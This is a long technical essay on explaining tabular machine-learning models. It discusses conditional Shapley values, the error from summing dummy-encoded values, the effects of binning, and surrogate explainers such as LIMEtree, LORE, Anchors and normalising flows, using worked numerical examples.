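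In the copy example, a model trained without x_1 learns to use x_2 and predicts just as well, so retraining gives 0.25 to each column, as conditional draws do.

Training a model for every subset usually takes too much computation. TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, needs much less. This neural network reads a labelled table together with new rows and predicts the missing labels without further training. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) use this to explain TabPFN's own predictions. They can remove a column by running the network again on the table without it, so they do not have to approximate the effect of retraining.

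*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses TabPFN to estimate conditional values. It describes running TabPFN on the present columns alone, and running it on the full table with the new row's absent columns marked as missing. A third version also adds blanks to the labelled table, so that the table includes examples of every pattern of present and absent columns. This version quickly becomes impractical because of a limit of 50,000 rows. Ten columns have 1,022 patterns with at least one column present and one absent, which leaves about 49 rows for each pattern. Fifteen columns have 32,766 patterns, which leaves fewer than two rows for each.

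Dropping the income column from TabPFN removes the feature entirely, so nobody has to invent a value for it. But TabPFN without that column is a different predictor, which can rely more heavily on debt or occupation to compensate. Comparing predictions with and without the column therefore shows what income adds for a system that can adapt to its absence, but not how a lender's fixed model uses income.

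### One category spread over several columns

So far, each column has been one feature. Many models cannot take a categorical variable such as occupation as input, so a preparation step converts it into one-hot columns, one for each category. Dummy encoding is similar but omits the column for one category and represents that category by zeros in all the others. Either way, one fact about a person becomes several features, and SHAP gives each a separate value. People often add these values up to get a value for the original variable, but the sum can be wrong.

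#### A person in two categories

Suppose a category has three equally common values, A, B and C. The dummy column d_A is 1 for A, d_B is 1 for B, and both are 0 for C. Another column, z, is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the category. The model is

f = z(1 − d_A)(1 − d_B),

so it returns 1 for people in category C with z = 1, and 0 for everyone else. The explained row is in category A with z = 1. Its prediction is 0 and the average prediction is 1/6.

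With draws from the data at large, the averages are as follows.

| Columns present | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 |
| z | 1/3 |
| d_A | 0 |
| d_B | 1/3 |
| z and d_A | 0 |
| z and d_B | 2/3 |
| d_A and d_B | 0 |
| All three | 0 |

The Shapley formula gives −7/18 for d_A, +2/18 for d_B and +2/18 for z, so the two dummies add up to −5/18. If the category enters as one feature, it gets −1/4 and z gets 1/12 instead of 2/18, so encoding the category changes z's Shapley value even though z itself is not encoded.

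The separate calculation includes an impossible case, a person in both A and B. When d_A is present and d_B is absent, SHAP keeps d_A = 1 and draws d_B from the data. A third of the drawn rows are in category B, so they produce the code d_A = d_B = 1. The formula happens to return 0 for this code, but no real row can have it, so the data cannot be used to determine what the formula should return.

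The formula z(1 − d_A − d_B) makes the same prediction as the original for everyone who can exist. For the impossible code with z = 1, it returns −1 instead of 0. With this formula the dummies add up to −1/4 and z gets 1/12, which matches the calculation with one feature. The whole discrepancy in the original therefore came from the prediction for the impossible code. If the model returns u for that code when z = 1 and 0 when z = 0, the dummies add up to

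−1/4 − (1 + u)/36.

A model that returns probabilities can have any u from 0 to 1, so the sum could be anywhere from about −0.28 to −0.31 without changing any real person's prediction.

#### Conditional draws do not repair the sum

Conditional draws never produce the impossible code, because every real row with d_A = 1 has d_B = 0. The sum is still wrong, but the error is smaller.

| Calculation | Value of the category | Value of z |
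|---|---|---|
| Sum of dummies, draws from the data at large | −0.278 | 0.111 |
| Sum of dummies, conditional draws | −0.264 | 0.097 |
| Category as one feature | −0.250 | 0.083 |

The remaining error comes from the number of features. With two dummies, z is added between them in a third of the orders, so its contribution is computed when the category is only partly specified, for example as "not B". This can't happen when the category is a single feature.

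Amoukou and colleagues prove that, for conditional draws, a category's correct Shapley value is found by adding all its columns to the coalition together. The usual practice of computing a value for each column and summing them is generally wrong. Their example model has three numerical columns and one category with three values. In the row they show, the values changed greatly with the encoding, and some changed sign. Across 1,000 new rows the errors were often large, and dummy encoding was much worse than one-hot. Their error measure divides by the correct value, so a small difference can look huge when that value is near zero, but this does not explain the changes of sign.

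*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) makes the same point for draws from the whole dataset, and calls taking the sum a "common misconception". It recommends the Owen value, which averages only over orders that keep a category's columns next to each other. In the example, this gives −3/8 to d_A and +1/8 to d_B, for a sum of −1/4. The separate values still depend on the impossible code, but its effect cancels in the sum.

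Even a correct Shapley value for one dummy is hard to interpret. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) shows that it can be a weighted average of differences between one category and several groups of categories. In the example, d_B gets a positive value because ruling out B makes C more likely, even though the person is in category A. A chart would show this as a bar for "not B" that raises the prediction.

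#### How often impossible codes occur

With one-hot encoding, impossible codes are common. Suppose SHAP is calculating the value of age for a nurse and fills in absent features from a teacher's row. In a random order of the columns, age falls between "nurse" and "teacher" a third of the time. The mixed row then has two occupations if "nurse" came first, because both columns are 1, and no occupation if "teacher" came first, because both are 0. A third of the comparisons with people in other occupations therefore use an impossible row, however many occupations there are.

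Treating the encoding step as part of the black box is an easy way to avoid invalid codes. The explainer then draws from the original categories, and the encoder turns each one into a valid code. Patel's random forest received 106 columns, but his explainers worked with only the 12 original ones. He also used rows from 40 real people as background data instead of averaged rows. Occupations were stored as whole numbers, so averaging them could produce a fraction that matched no occupation, which the encoder would have turned into a row of zeros.

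### How far a change of encoding moves the values

Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed in the earlier example, where binning reduced the weight of age from 0.99 to 0.37. (Elsewhere, their paper gives the original weight as −0.59, so the size of the drop is uncertain.) In their larger sensitivity experiments, they trained a new model for each encoding, so the changes of up to 20 positions in age's rank combine the encoding's effect on the explanation with its effect on the model.

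The 20-position shift also depends on one-hot encoding. The income data has only eight original features, so a feature could move at most seven places if the ranking counted each feature once. The ranking must have counted the encoded columns separately. Smaller changes were more common. When age was the most important feature, it often dropped three to five positions.

Hwang and colleagues tried several ways of merging race categories. In data on public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero. Some reduction is inevitable, because a model cannot use a distinction that has been removed from its input. Hwang and colleagues also calculated the importance of race by adding the Shapley values of its one-hot columns, so these figures may contain the error described above.

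In his main experiment, Patel kept the model fixed and replaced ages with the midpoints of three, five or ten bins. He then compared the resulting change with the variation between repeated runs.

| Equal-width bins for age | Median change in age's Shapley value | Compared with changing only the random seed | Predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0215 | 59 times as large | 5.8% of people |
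| 5 | 0.0033 | 9 times as large | 1.7% of people |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 3.4 times as large | 0.8% of people |

The changes were clearly real, but they rarely affected the order of the features. The median rank correlation between the original and new explanations was at least 0.979, and the three most important features were typically the same. Binning would therefore make little difference to a shortlist of important features. It might noticeably affect a comparison between the sizes of age's and occupation's contributions, because with three bins the change was typically about 5% of the total size of all the values.

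Patel also proves that, for KernelSHAP, binning age in front of a fixed model is the same as binning the ages in the explained row and the background rows and then explaining the original model. The explanation therefore changes only because the model receives different ages. With three equal-width bins, for example, it receives an age of 29 for everyone younger than about 41. These results cover one dataset, one model and one column, so they don't show that Hwang and colleagues' larger changes are unusual.

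### Translating values back into readable features

A model's columns are often easier for software to use than for people to read. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) conclude from their experience with real applications that even a simple regression can be impossible to understand if its features are uninterpretable. They consider converting model-ready data back into readable features just as essential as preparing the data for the model.

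Amoukou and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible transformation of a single column leaves its conditional Shapley value unchanged, as long as the model's predictions stay the same. If the model uses the logarithm of income, the explainer can therefore assign that column's Shapley value to income in pounds. Linear surrogates lack this property. For a categorical column, however, the explainer has to add all the encoded columns to a coalition together.

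Features built from several columns are harder to translate. Suppose a model's prediction equals an applicant's debt divided by income. Incomes are 20 or 40 thousand and debts are 10 or 20 thousand, with all four combinations equally common. An applicant with an income of 40 thousand and a debt of 20 thousand has a ratio of 0.5, slightly below the average of 0.5625, so the ratio as a single feature gets a value of about −0.06. If the explainer treats the division as part of the black box and uses the original columns, income gets about −0.22 and debt about +0.16. The ratio's value is the sum of these two larger effects, which largely cancel, and no rule for dividing up −0.06 could recover them.

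This approach requires the original columns and the code that combines them. *Latent SHAP* (2022) covers cases where the explainer can translate the model's inputs into readable features but has no inverse for that translation. It instead models the statistical relationship between the two sets of features, so it doesn't need to rebuild a full row. However, it can't restore distinctions that the readable features leave out.

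## Explainers that learn their own regions or keep the original features

An explainer for a tabular model can train a decision tree on the original columns, search for a rule that keeps the prediction the same, fit a linear model to the raw numbers, or recode the whole row with an invertible neural network. None of these methods requires cutting each column into bins before fitting a surrogate.

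| Explainer | Do different rows share a description? | Is the description faithful? | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree on the original columns | Yes, all rows in a leaf | Only if the model is constant in each leaf | Several chains of conditions |
| Single rule | Yes, all rows that satisfy it | Only if those rows get the same prediction | One chain of conditions |
| Linear model on the original columns | No | Always | One slope per column |
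| Invertible network | No, if the columns are continuous | Always | Numbers with no ready meaning |

### A decision tree as the surrogate

The trees in the third section only set bin boundaries, but a tree can also be the surrogate itself. The explainer samples full rows, runs the black box on them, and trains a tree to predict the outputs from the original columns.

For the lending model, a tree with three leaves, one for each income range, matches the black box for every possible applicant. It shows the middle-income applicant that a lower income would have hurt and a higher one would have helped, and it does not use debt. With its default features, LIME gave income a weight of zero for the same applicant.

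The tree still merges all the incomes in a leaf, but this does no harm here, just as binning alone did none. The tree avoids the yes-or-no step, which merged low earners with high earners. It also avoids reconstruction, because the explainer starts from full rows.

Sokol and Flach (2025) write in *LIMETREE* that a tree trained on the original columns implicitly builds a "locally faithful and meaningful" representation. How faithful the representation is depends on the model. For the earlier model f(x) = x, a tree with four equal leaves leaves only 6.25% of the variation unexplained, compared with 44% to 94% for four bins after binarisation. But if the model averages ten evenly spread columns, a tree that cuts each column in half needs 2^10 = 1,024 leaves and still leaves 25% unexplained. A linear surrogate on the same columns reproduces this model exactly with only ten weights.

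The position of a cut also depends on the sample. If the sampled incomes closest to the step at 30,000 pounds are 27,000 and 35,000, standard software puts the cut halfway between them, at 31,000. An applicant earning 30,500 then falls in the wrong leaf. The explainer can easily fix this because it can query the black box at any income. Each query at the midpoint halves the gap, so ten queries narrow it from 8,000 pounds to about 8.

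#### A tree and a straight line on two moons

Sokol and colleagues compared a tree surrogate with a linear one on "two moons", an artificial dataset whose two classes form interlocking crescents. The black box was a random forest, and both surrogates used the two original columns to predict the probability of the blue class near one chosen point.

The linear surrogate gave the horizontal column a weight of −1.10 and the vertical column a weight of 0.69. It placed part of the red crescent on the blue side, and the probabilities it returned could be below 0 or above 1. The tree followed the border much more closely, using rules such as "blue if the horizontal value is at most 0.265 or the vertical value is above 0.609".

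Sokol and colleagues conclude that trees are better for complex borders. Their plots support this for the point shown, but they say they selected that point carefully, and they give no fidelity scores. Their choice of black box also favours the tree, because a random forest's border consists of horizontal and vertical steps, which a tree can copy easily. A black box with a smooth diagonal border would be a harder test.

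They also say that the linear weights "do not carry any particular meaning" because the surrogate had no interpretable representation. This is too strong, since a weight of −1.10 means that the surrogate's output falls by 0.11 when the horizontal value rises by 0.1. The weights are poor here because no straight line fits the border.

### When a tree can match the black box perfectly

*LIMETREE*, which began as the preprint *LIMEtree* (2020), uses one tree to predict the probabilities of several classes at once. LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, and the resulting explanations can conflict. The basic version of the tree takes yes-or-no features, as LIME's surrogate does, so the translation step still matters. Sokol and Flach prove two results about when such a tree has perfect fidelity.

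#### Lemma 1: one correct input per leaf

An ordinary regression tree returns the average prediction of the rows in each leaf. Sokol and Flach propose to overwrite these averages as follows.

1. For each leaf, find the code that reaches it with the fewest noes. The conditions on the way to the leaf fix some answers, and all the others become yes, so there is exactly one such code.
2. Turn the code back into a full input.
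3. Query the black box with that input and store its prediction in the leaf.

Lemma 1 states that if inputs and codes correspond one to one, the surrogate matches the black box exactly on this set of codes. This holds because each code in the set stands for a single input, and its leaf now contains the black box's prediction for that input.

The guarantee covers only one code per leaf, and the overwriting can make the surrogate worse everywhere else. The earlier job-or-mortgage model returns 0.8 for applicants with exactly one of the two and 0.2 for everyone else. Suppose the explained applicant has both and the tree splits only on whether a person has a job. Each leaf contains one prediction of 0.2 and one of 0.8, so it returns their average, 0.5, and the tree's mean squared error is 0.09. Overwriting changes the value to 0.2 in the leaf for people with a job and 0.8 in the other. The tree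 then matches the model for everyone with a mortgage, but it is off by 0.6 for everyone else, which doubles the mean squared error to 0.18.

#### Corollary 1: one leaf per code

Corollary 1 covers a tree grown until each of the 2^d codes has its own leaf. Lemma 1 then applies to every code, so the surrogate matches the black box on all of them.

Such a tree is a lookup table, with 256 leaves for a picture with eight segments and 1,024 for a dataset with ten columns. Sokol and Flach argue that its size need not bother the reader, because the explainer can extract short answers from it. For a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, it can report that hiding the ball changes the prediction to "golden retriever" with 97% probability. A complete lookup table stores and organises such answers, but the explainer could get the same one by hiding the ball and querying the black box directly.

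#### Why numerical columns break both results

Sokol and Flach state the condition in Lemma 1 as a "deterministic" map from inputs to codes, and add that the map must be one-to-one. Only the one-to-one requirement rules out binned tables. Binning is deterministic, since an income of 45 thousand always falls in the same bin. The formula in their proof does not rule them out either. It requires that encoding an input rebuilt from a code returns the same code. LIME's reconstruction meets this requirement, because a number drawn from a bin always falls back into it.

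The rebuilt row is not unique. In the lending example, a "no" for income can be rebuilt as a low income on one draw and a high income on the next. The single number in a leaf can't match the predictions for both rows, however deep the tree is.

The proof would hold with the fixed rule from the second section, in which "no" always means an income of 75 thousand, but only for the 2^d rebuilt rows. Faithfulness is the useful way to extend the result to tables. If the black box is constant in every cell, it doesn't matter which row the explainer rebuilds, and a complete tree matches the model for all rows. The blood pressure model from the earlier sections meets this condition for a patient in the healthy range.

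### How well LIMEtree's surrogates fit

*LIMETREE* reports fidelity on three image datasets and two tabular datasets. The scores below are mean squared errors for the probability of the black box's top predicted class, with more weight on inputs near the explained one.

| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Tree at two thirds of full depth | Tree at full depth | Full-depth tree with overwritten leaves |
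|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (images) | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.073 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 0.033 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| Wine (table) | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.554 |
| Forest cover types (table) | 0.059 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.456 |

The zeros for images follow from Corollary 1. For each image, Sokol and Flach fitted the tree to every possible combination of hidden segments, so a full-depth tree was guaranteed to match the model's output on all of them.

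The tabular experiment used MixUp, the local sampler mentioned earlier, to draw 10,000 artificial rows around each explained row. It then binned the sample at its own quartiles and converted the bins to binary features. The experiment therefore compares tree surrogates with linear ones on LIME-style features. It doesn't test trees on the original columns, where they should do best.

#### How much of the error comes from the features

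The full-depth scores for tables give the lowest error that any surrogate built on these features can reach. A full-depth tree returns the average prediction in each cell, so its error is the average variance inside cells. For the wine data this limit is 0.007, about a quarter of the linear surrogate's error of 0.029. The rest comes from fitting a linear model to the features. For the forest data, the features account for only about a tenth of the error. Patel's experiment, described earlier, could not separate the error due to the features from the error due to the linear model.

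These limits could be too low because a row alone in its cell has no variance. The wine table's 13 columns allow 8,192 codes for 10,000 rows, which could leave many rows alone. But a wine tree at two thirds of full depth has at most 512 leaves, with about 20 rows per leaf on average, and its error is still only 0.008. This makes the wine result fairly reliable. The forest data has 54 columns, and there is no similar evidence for its result.

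The limits also apply only to rows near the explained one. LIME's default sample covers the whole table, and a "no" in one of its features covers a wider range of values, so its features probably lose more information.

Sokol and Flach say the shallower trees beat LIME at two thirds of its complexity. They measure a tree's complexity by its depth and a linear model's by its number of non-zero weights, both divided by the number of features. By this measure, a tree with up to 512 leaves is simpler than a list of 13 weights for the wine data.

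#### The tree that did worse than a constant

The overwritten trees did very badly on tabular data. Their mean squared errors were 0.554 and 0.456, whereas a surrogate that always returned 0.5 could not have an error above 0.25.

Sokol and Flach blame random reconstruction, since one code can stand for many rows. That explains why the trees got worse, but not how much worse they got. If each leaf held the prediction for a random one of its sampled rows, the expected error would be twice the variance inside the leaf. For the wine data that is about 0.014, and the reported error is roughly 40 times as large. Unless there is a mistake in the calculation, the black box's predictions for the rebuilt rows must have been very different from its predictions for the sampled rows with the same codes.

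#### Whether people can read the trees

In a pilot study in *LIMETREE*, eight people used both LIME's charts and a tree to interpret a model's predictions for pictures that contained three objects. They were asked how the presence of one object affected the model's confidence in another, and answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree. All eight rated the charts easy or very easy to use and the tree difficult or very difficult, although six had a background in machine learning.

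Eight people are too few to show a difference in accuracy. The questions were also about relations between objects, which a tree for several classes can show directly. The ratings are more striking because they were unanimous. Sokol and Flach suggest that participants misread LIME's charts and were overconfident. If so, how well people think they understood an explanation is a poor measure of its readability. The study used images, so it doesn't show how people would handle numerical thresholds.

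Shorter rules can make trees easier to read. *Enhancing Cost-Sensitive Tree-Based XAI Surrogate Method* (2025) trains surrogate trees that penalise some classification mistakes more than others, based on the distance between the centres of the classes. Across several datasets, these trees produced fewer and shorter rules on average than other tree-based and rule-based explainers. With fewer rules, however, each rule covers a larger region, so readers also need to know how much the black box's predictions vary within it.

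### Rules for a single decision

Many applicants want to know about the decision rather than the probability. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose probability is at least 0.6. It then approves applicants who earn 60 thousand or more and refuses everyone else.

#### LORE: a tree around the decision

Guidotti and colleagues introduced LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations) in 2018. It generates artificial neighbours of the explained row with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters rows and keeps the most suitable ones. Some neighbours get the same decision as the explained row and others get a different one. LORE then trains a decision tree on these neighbours and extracts two kinds of rule from it. The path to the explained row's leaf gives the reason for the decision, and the paths to leaves with a different decision show what would have to change.

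For the middle-income applicant, an ideal tree splits once, at an income of 60 thousand. The reason is "income below 60 thousand, so refused", and the alternative is "income of at least 60 thousand, so approved". LORE learns the thresholds when it fits the tree, so it needs no predefined bins. Searching for rows with each decision also guarantees that the sample contains both, whereas a sampler that stays too close to the explained row may find only one.

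The tree is trained on decisions, so its representation is faithful to the decision but not to the probability, and the step at 30 thousand disappears. That is harmless for an applicant who only wants to be approved, but someone on 20 thousand gets the same explanation as someone on 45 thousand, although their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5.

The 2018 paper reported that LORE imitated black boxes more accurately than earlier methods. As with any local surrogate, LORE's rules are reliable only where it generated neighbours. If the lender also refused applicants who earned more than 200 thousand, and no neighbour earned that much, the rule for approval would be wrong for them.

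#### Anchors: a rule that holds the prediction fixed

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, published Anchors in 2018. An anchor is a list of conditions that the explained row meets and that almost guarantee its prediction. If A is the set of rows that meet the conditions, the rule's precision is

P(f(z) = f(x*) | z is in A),

where f returns the decision and z is a randomly drawn row. The method looks for rules whose precision exceeds a chosen level, such as 95%, and prefers those with high coverage, the share of all rows that meet the conditions. It starts with an empty rule, tries adding one condition at a time, and draws more rows until it is confident which candidates are best.

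For the refused applicant with middle income and middle debt, the nine rows of the lending example give these scores.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 67% | 100% |
| Debt in the middle bin | 67% | 33% |
| Income between 30 and 60 thousand | 100% | 33% |
| Income below 60 thousand | 100% | 67% |

Unlike LIME's weight, precision depends only on rows that meet the rule, so the mix of low and high earners among the "no" rows doesn't affect it. However, the rule "income between 30 and 60 thousand" doesn't show whether a higher or lower income would help the applicant.

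Precision also measures faithfulness inside one cell. If we code the two decisions as 0 and 1, decisions inside the cell have a variance of p(1 − p) when the rule's precision is p, so 95% precision means a variance of 0.0475. The guarantee requires enough sampled rows but, unlike Lemma 1, doesn't require an invertible map. It holds only for the distribution the rows come from. If the explainer combines columns from different people, the guarantee also covers applicants who couldn't exist.

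For numerical columns, the usual version of Anchors still relies on bins made in advance, because its conditions can only refer to existing boundaries. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who earn more than 60 thousand and doesn't use debt. The income quartiles are 25, 45 and 70 thousand, and incomes are spread evenly inside each bin. For an approved applicant who earns 65 thousand, the rule "income between 45 and 70 thousand" has a precision of only 40%, because the model refuses most people in that bin. The broader rule "income above 45 thousand" reaches 70%, and adding conditions on debt cannot help. No rule that covers this applicant reaches 95%, although a tree would easily find the single threshold that determines the decision.

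Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin reported a user study in which people given anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people given linear explanations. This result supports the format of the explanation, but the method could still fail to find a good rule if a boundary is badly placed.

### A linear surrogate on the original columns

If the surrogate uses the original columns, the map φ leaves each row unchanged. The representation is then invertible and perfectly faithful, and all the remaining error comes from the surrogate being linear. The weights become slopes, which mean something different from LIME's weights for ranges, as the first section explained.

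For the lending model, the slopes fix one of LIME's worst failures. Suppose the explainer draws incomes from a bell curve centred on the applicant's income, independently of debt. With a large sample, the least-squares weight of income is the sum of the heights of the model's steps, each multiplied by the height of the bell curve at that step. For an applicant on 45 thousand, the weight depends on the width of the curve as follows.

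| Standard deviation of sampled incomes | Weight, per extra 10 thousand |
|---|---|
| 5 thousand | 0.005 |
| 10 thousand | 0.078 |
| 15 thousand | 0.097 |
| 30 thousand | 0.070 |

The weight is always positive, which is the right direction. With a standard deviation of 5 thousand, it is +0.22 for both the applicant on 32 thousand and the one on 58 thousand. With yes-or-no features, the same samples gave these two applicants weights with opposite signs.

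But the size of the weight still depends heavily on the neighbourhood. None of these values shows that, for the applicant on 45 thousand, an extra 10 thousand changes nothing and an extra 15 thousand raises the probability by 0.3. A very narrow neighbourhood gives a weight of almost zero because it misses both steps, so a reader could conclude that the model ignores income.

A good score on a few rows doesn't rule this out. If the three incomes in the example table are 15, 45 and 75 thousand, a straight line with a slope of 0.01 per thousand matches all nine rows exactly. But for an income of 58 thousand, the line returns 0.63, while the model returns 0.5.

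#### Units and penalties

Besides making slopes comparable, rescaling the columns keeps the ridge penalty from treating them unequally. For one column, a penalty of λ multiplies the slope by

S/(S + λ),

where S is the sum of the squared distances of the sampled values from their mean. For the nine incomes above, measured in thousands, S is 5,400, so a penalty of 1 hardly changes the slope. Measured in millions, S is 0.0054, and the same penalty removes more than 99% of the slope. The choice between thousands and millions would decide whether income appears in the explanation.

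The usual remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation in the training data, but this makes the weights depend on people far from the applicant. If one person who earns 5 million is added to 100 people whose incomes have a mean of 45 thousand and a standard deviation of 20 thousand, the standard deviation rises to about 490 thousand. If the model and its slope stay the same, income's weight per standard deviation becomes almost 25 times as large, and income may move to the top of the chart. A weight in natural units, such as "per extra 10 thousand earned", avoids this, but readers must then compare unlike units themselves.

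### Codes from an invertible network

A normalising flow is a neural network h that turns each row into an equally long list of numbers and can always reverse the calculation. Its training makes the codes of real rows follow a standard bell curve in every direction. This gives a formula for how common a row x is:

p(x) = p_U(h(x)) · |det J(x)|,

where p_U is the density of the bell curve and J(x) contains the slopes of h at x. The determinant corrects for how much h stretches or squeezes the space around the row.

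Invertibility comes from the way the network is built. A typical layer for two columns keeps the first and rescales and shifts the second by amounts that depend on the first:

u_1 = x_1 and u_2 = x_2 · exp(s(x_1)) + t(x_1).

The functions s and t can be complicated networks. To undo the layer, one reads x_1 from u_1, recomputes s and t, subtracts the shift and divides by the scale. Further layers swap the roles of the columns, and the whole network is invertible because each layer is.

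Flows can help with counterfactuals, which are altered rows that get a different prediction. The explainer changes the code of the explained row until the prediction changes, then decodes the result. Suppose debt is typically half of income, and a simple flow uses the codes

u_1 = income and u_2 = debt − income/2.

An applicant with an income of 45 thousand and a debt of 20 thousand has the code (45, −2.5). Raising the first number to 60 and decoding gives an income of 60 thousand and a debt of 27.5 thousand. The new applicant is realistic, because debt has risen with income as it does in the data. But the lending model ignores debt, so an income of 60 thousand with the old debt would also get 0.8. A reader could wrongly conclude that the applicant needs to borrow more.

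#### Why the axes have no ready meaning

Here the second number has a clear meaning (debt compared with what is typical for the income) only because we wrote the formula. In a network with many layers, each number can depend on every column.

Training doesn't favour readable axes either. A standard bell curve looks the same after any rotation, so rotating all the codes gives another flow that fits the data equally well, however much data there is. Suppose a linear surrogate on two codes has weights of 0.3 and 0. After a 45-degree rotation, the same surrogate has weights of about 0.21 and 0.21. Its predictions are unchanged, but a reader would now think both codes matter equally.

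Invertibility also has limits in real tables. If 80% of applicants have no debt, an invertible map of that column must give them all the same code. A bell curve never puts 80% of its probability on one point, so the flow cannot produce the bell curve it was trained to produce. Categories cause the same problem. A common workaround is to add random noise to such values before encoding and round the result after decoding, but many codes then decode to the same value, so codes and original rows no longer match one-to-one.

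A flow is therefore more useful for searching than for describing. The explainer can use the flow's codes to find realistic alternatives and show the decoded rows in the original columns. It can then reset each changed column to its old value to check whether the prediction depends on that change. In the lending example, this check would remove the extra debt.
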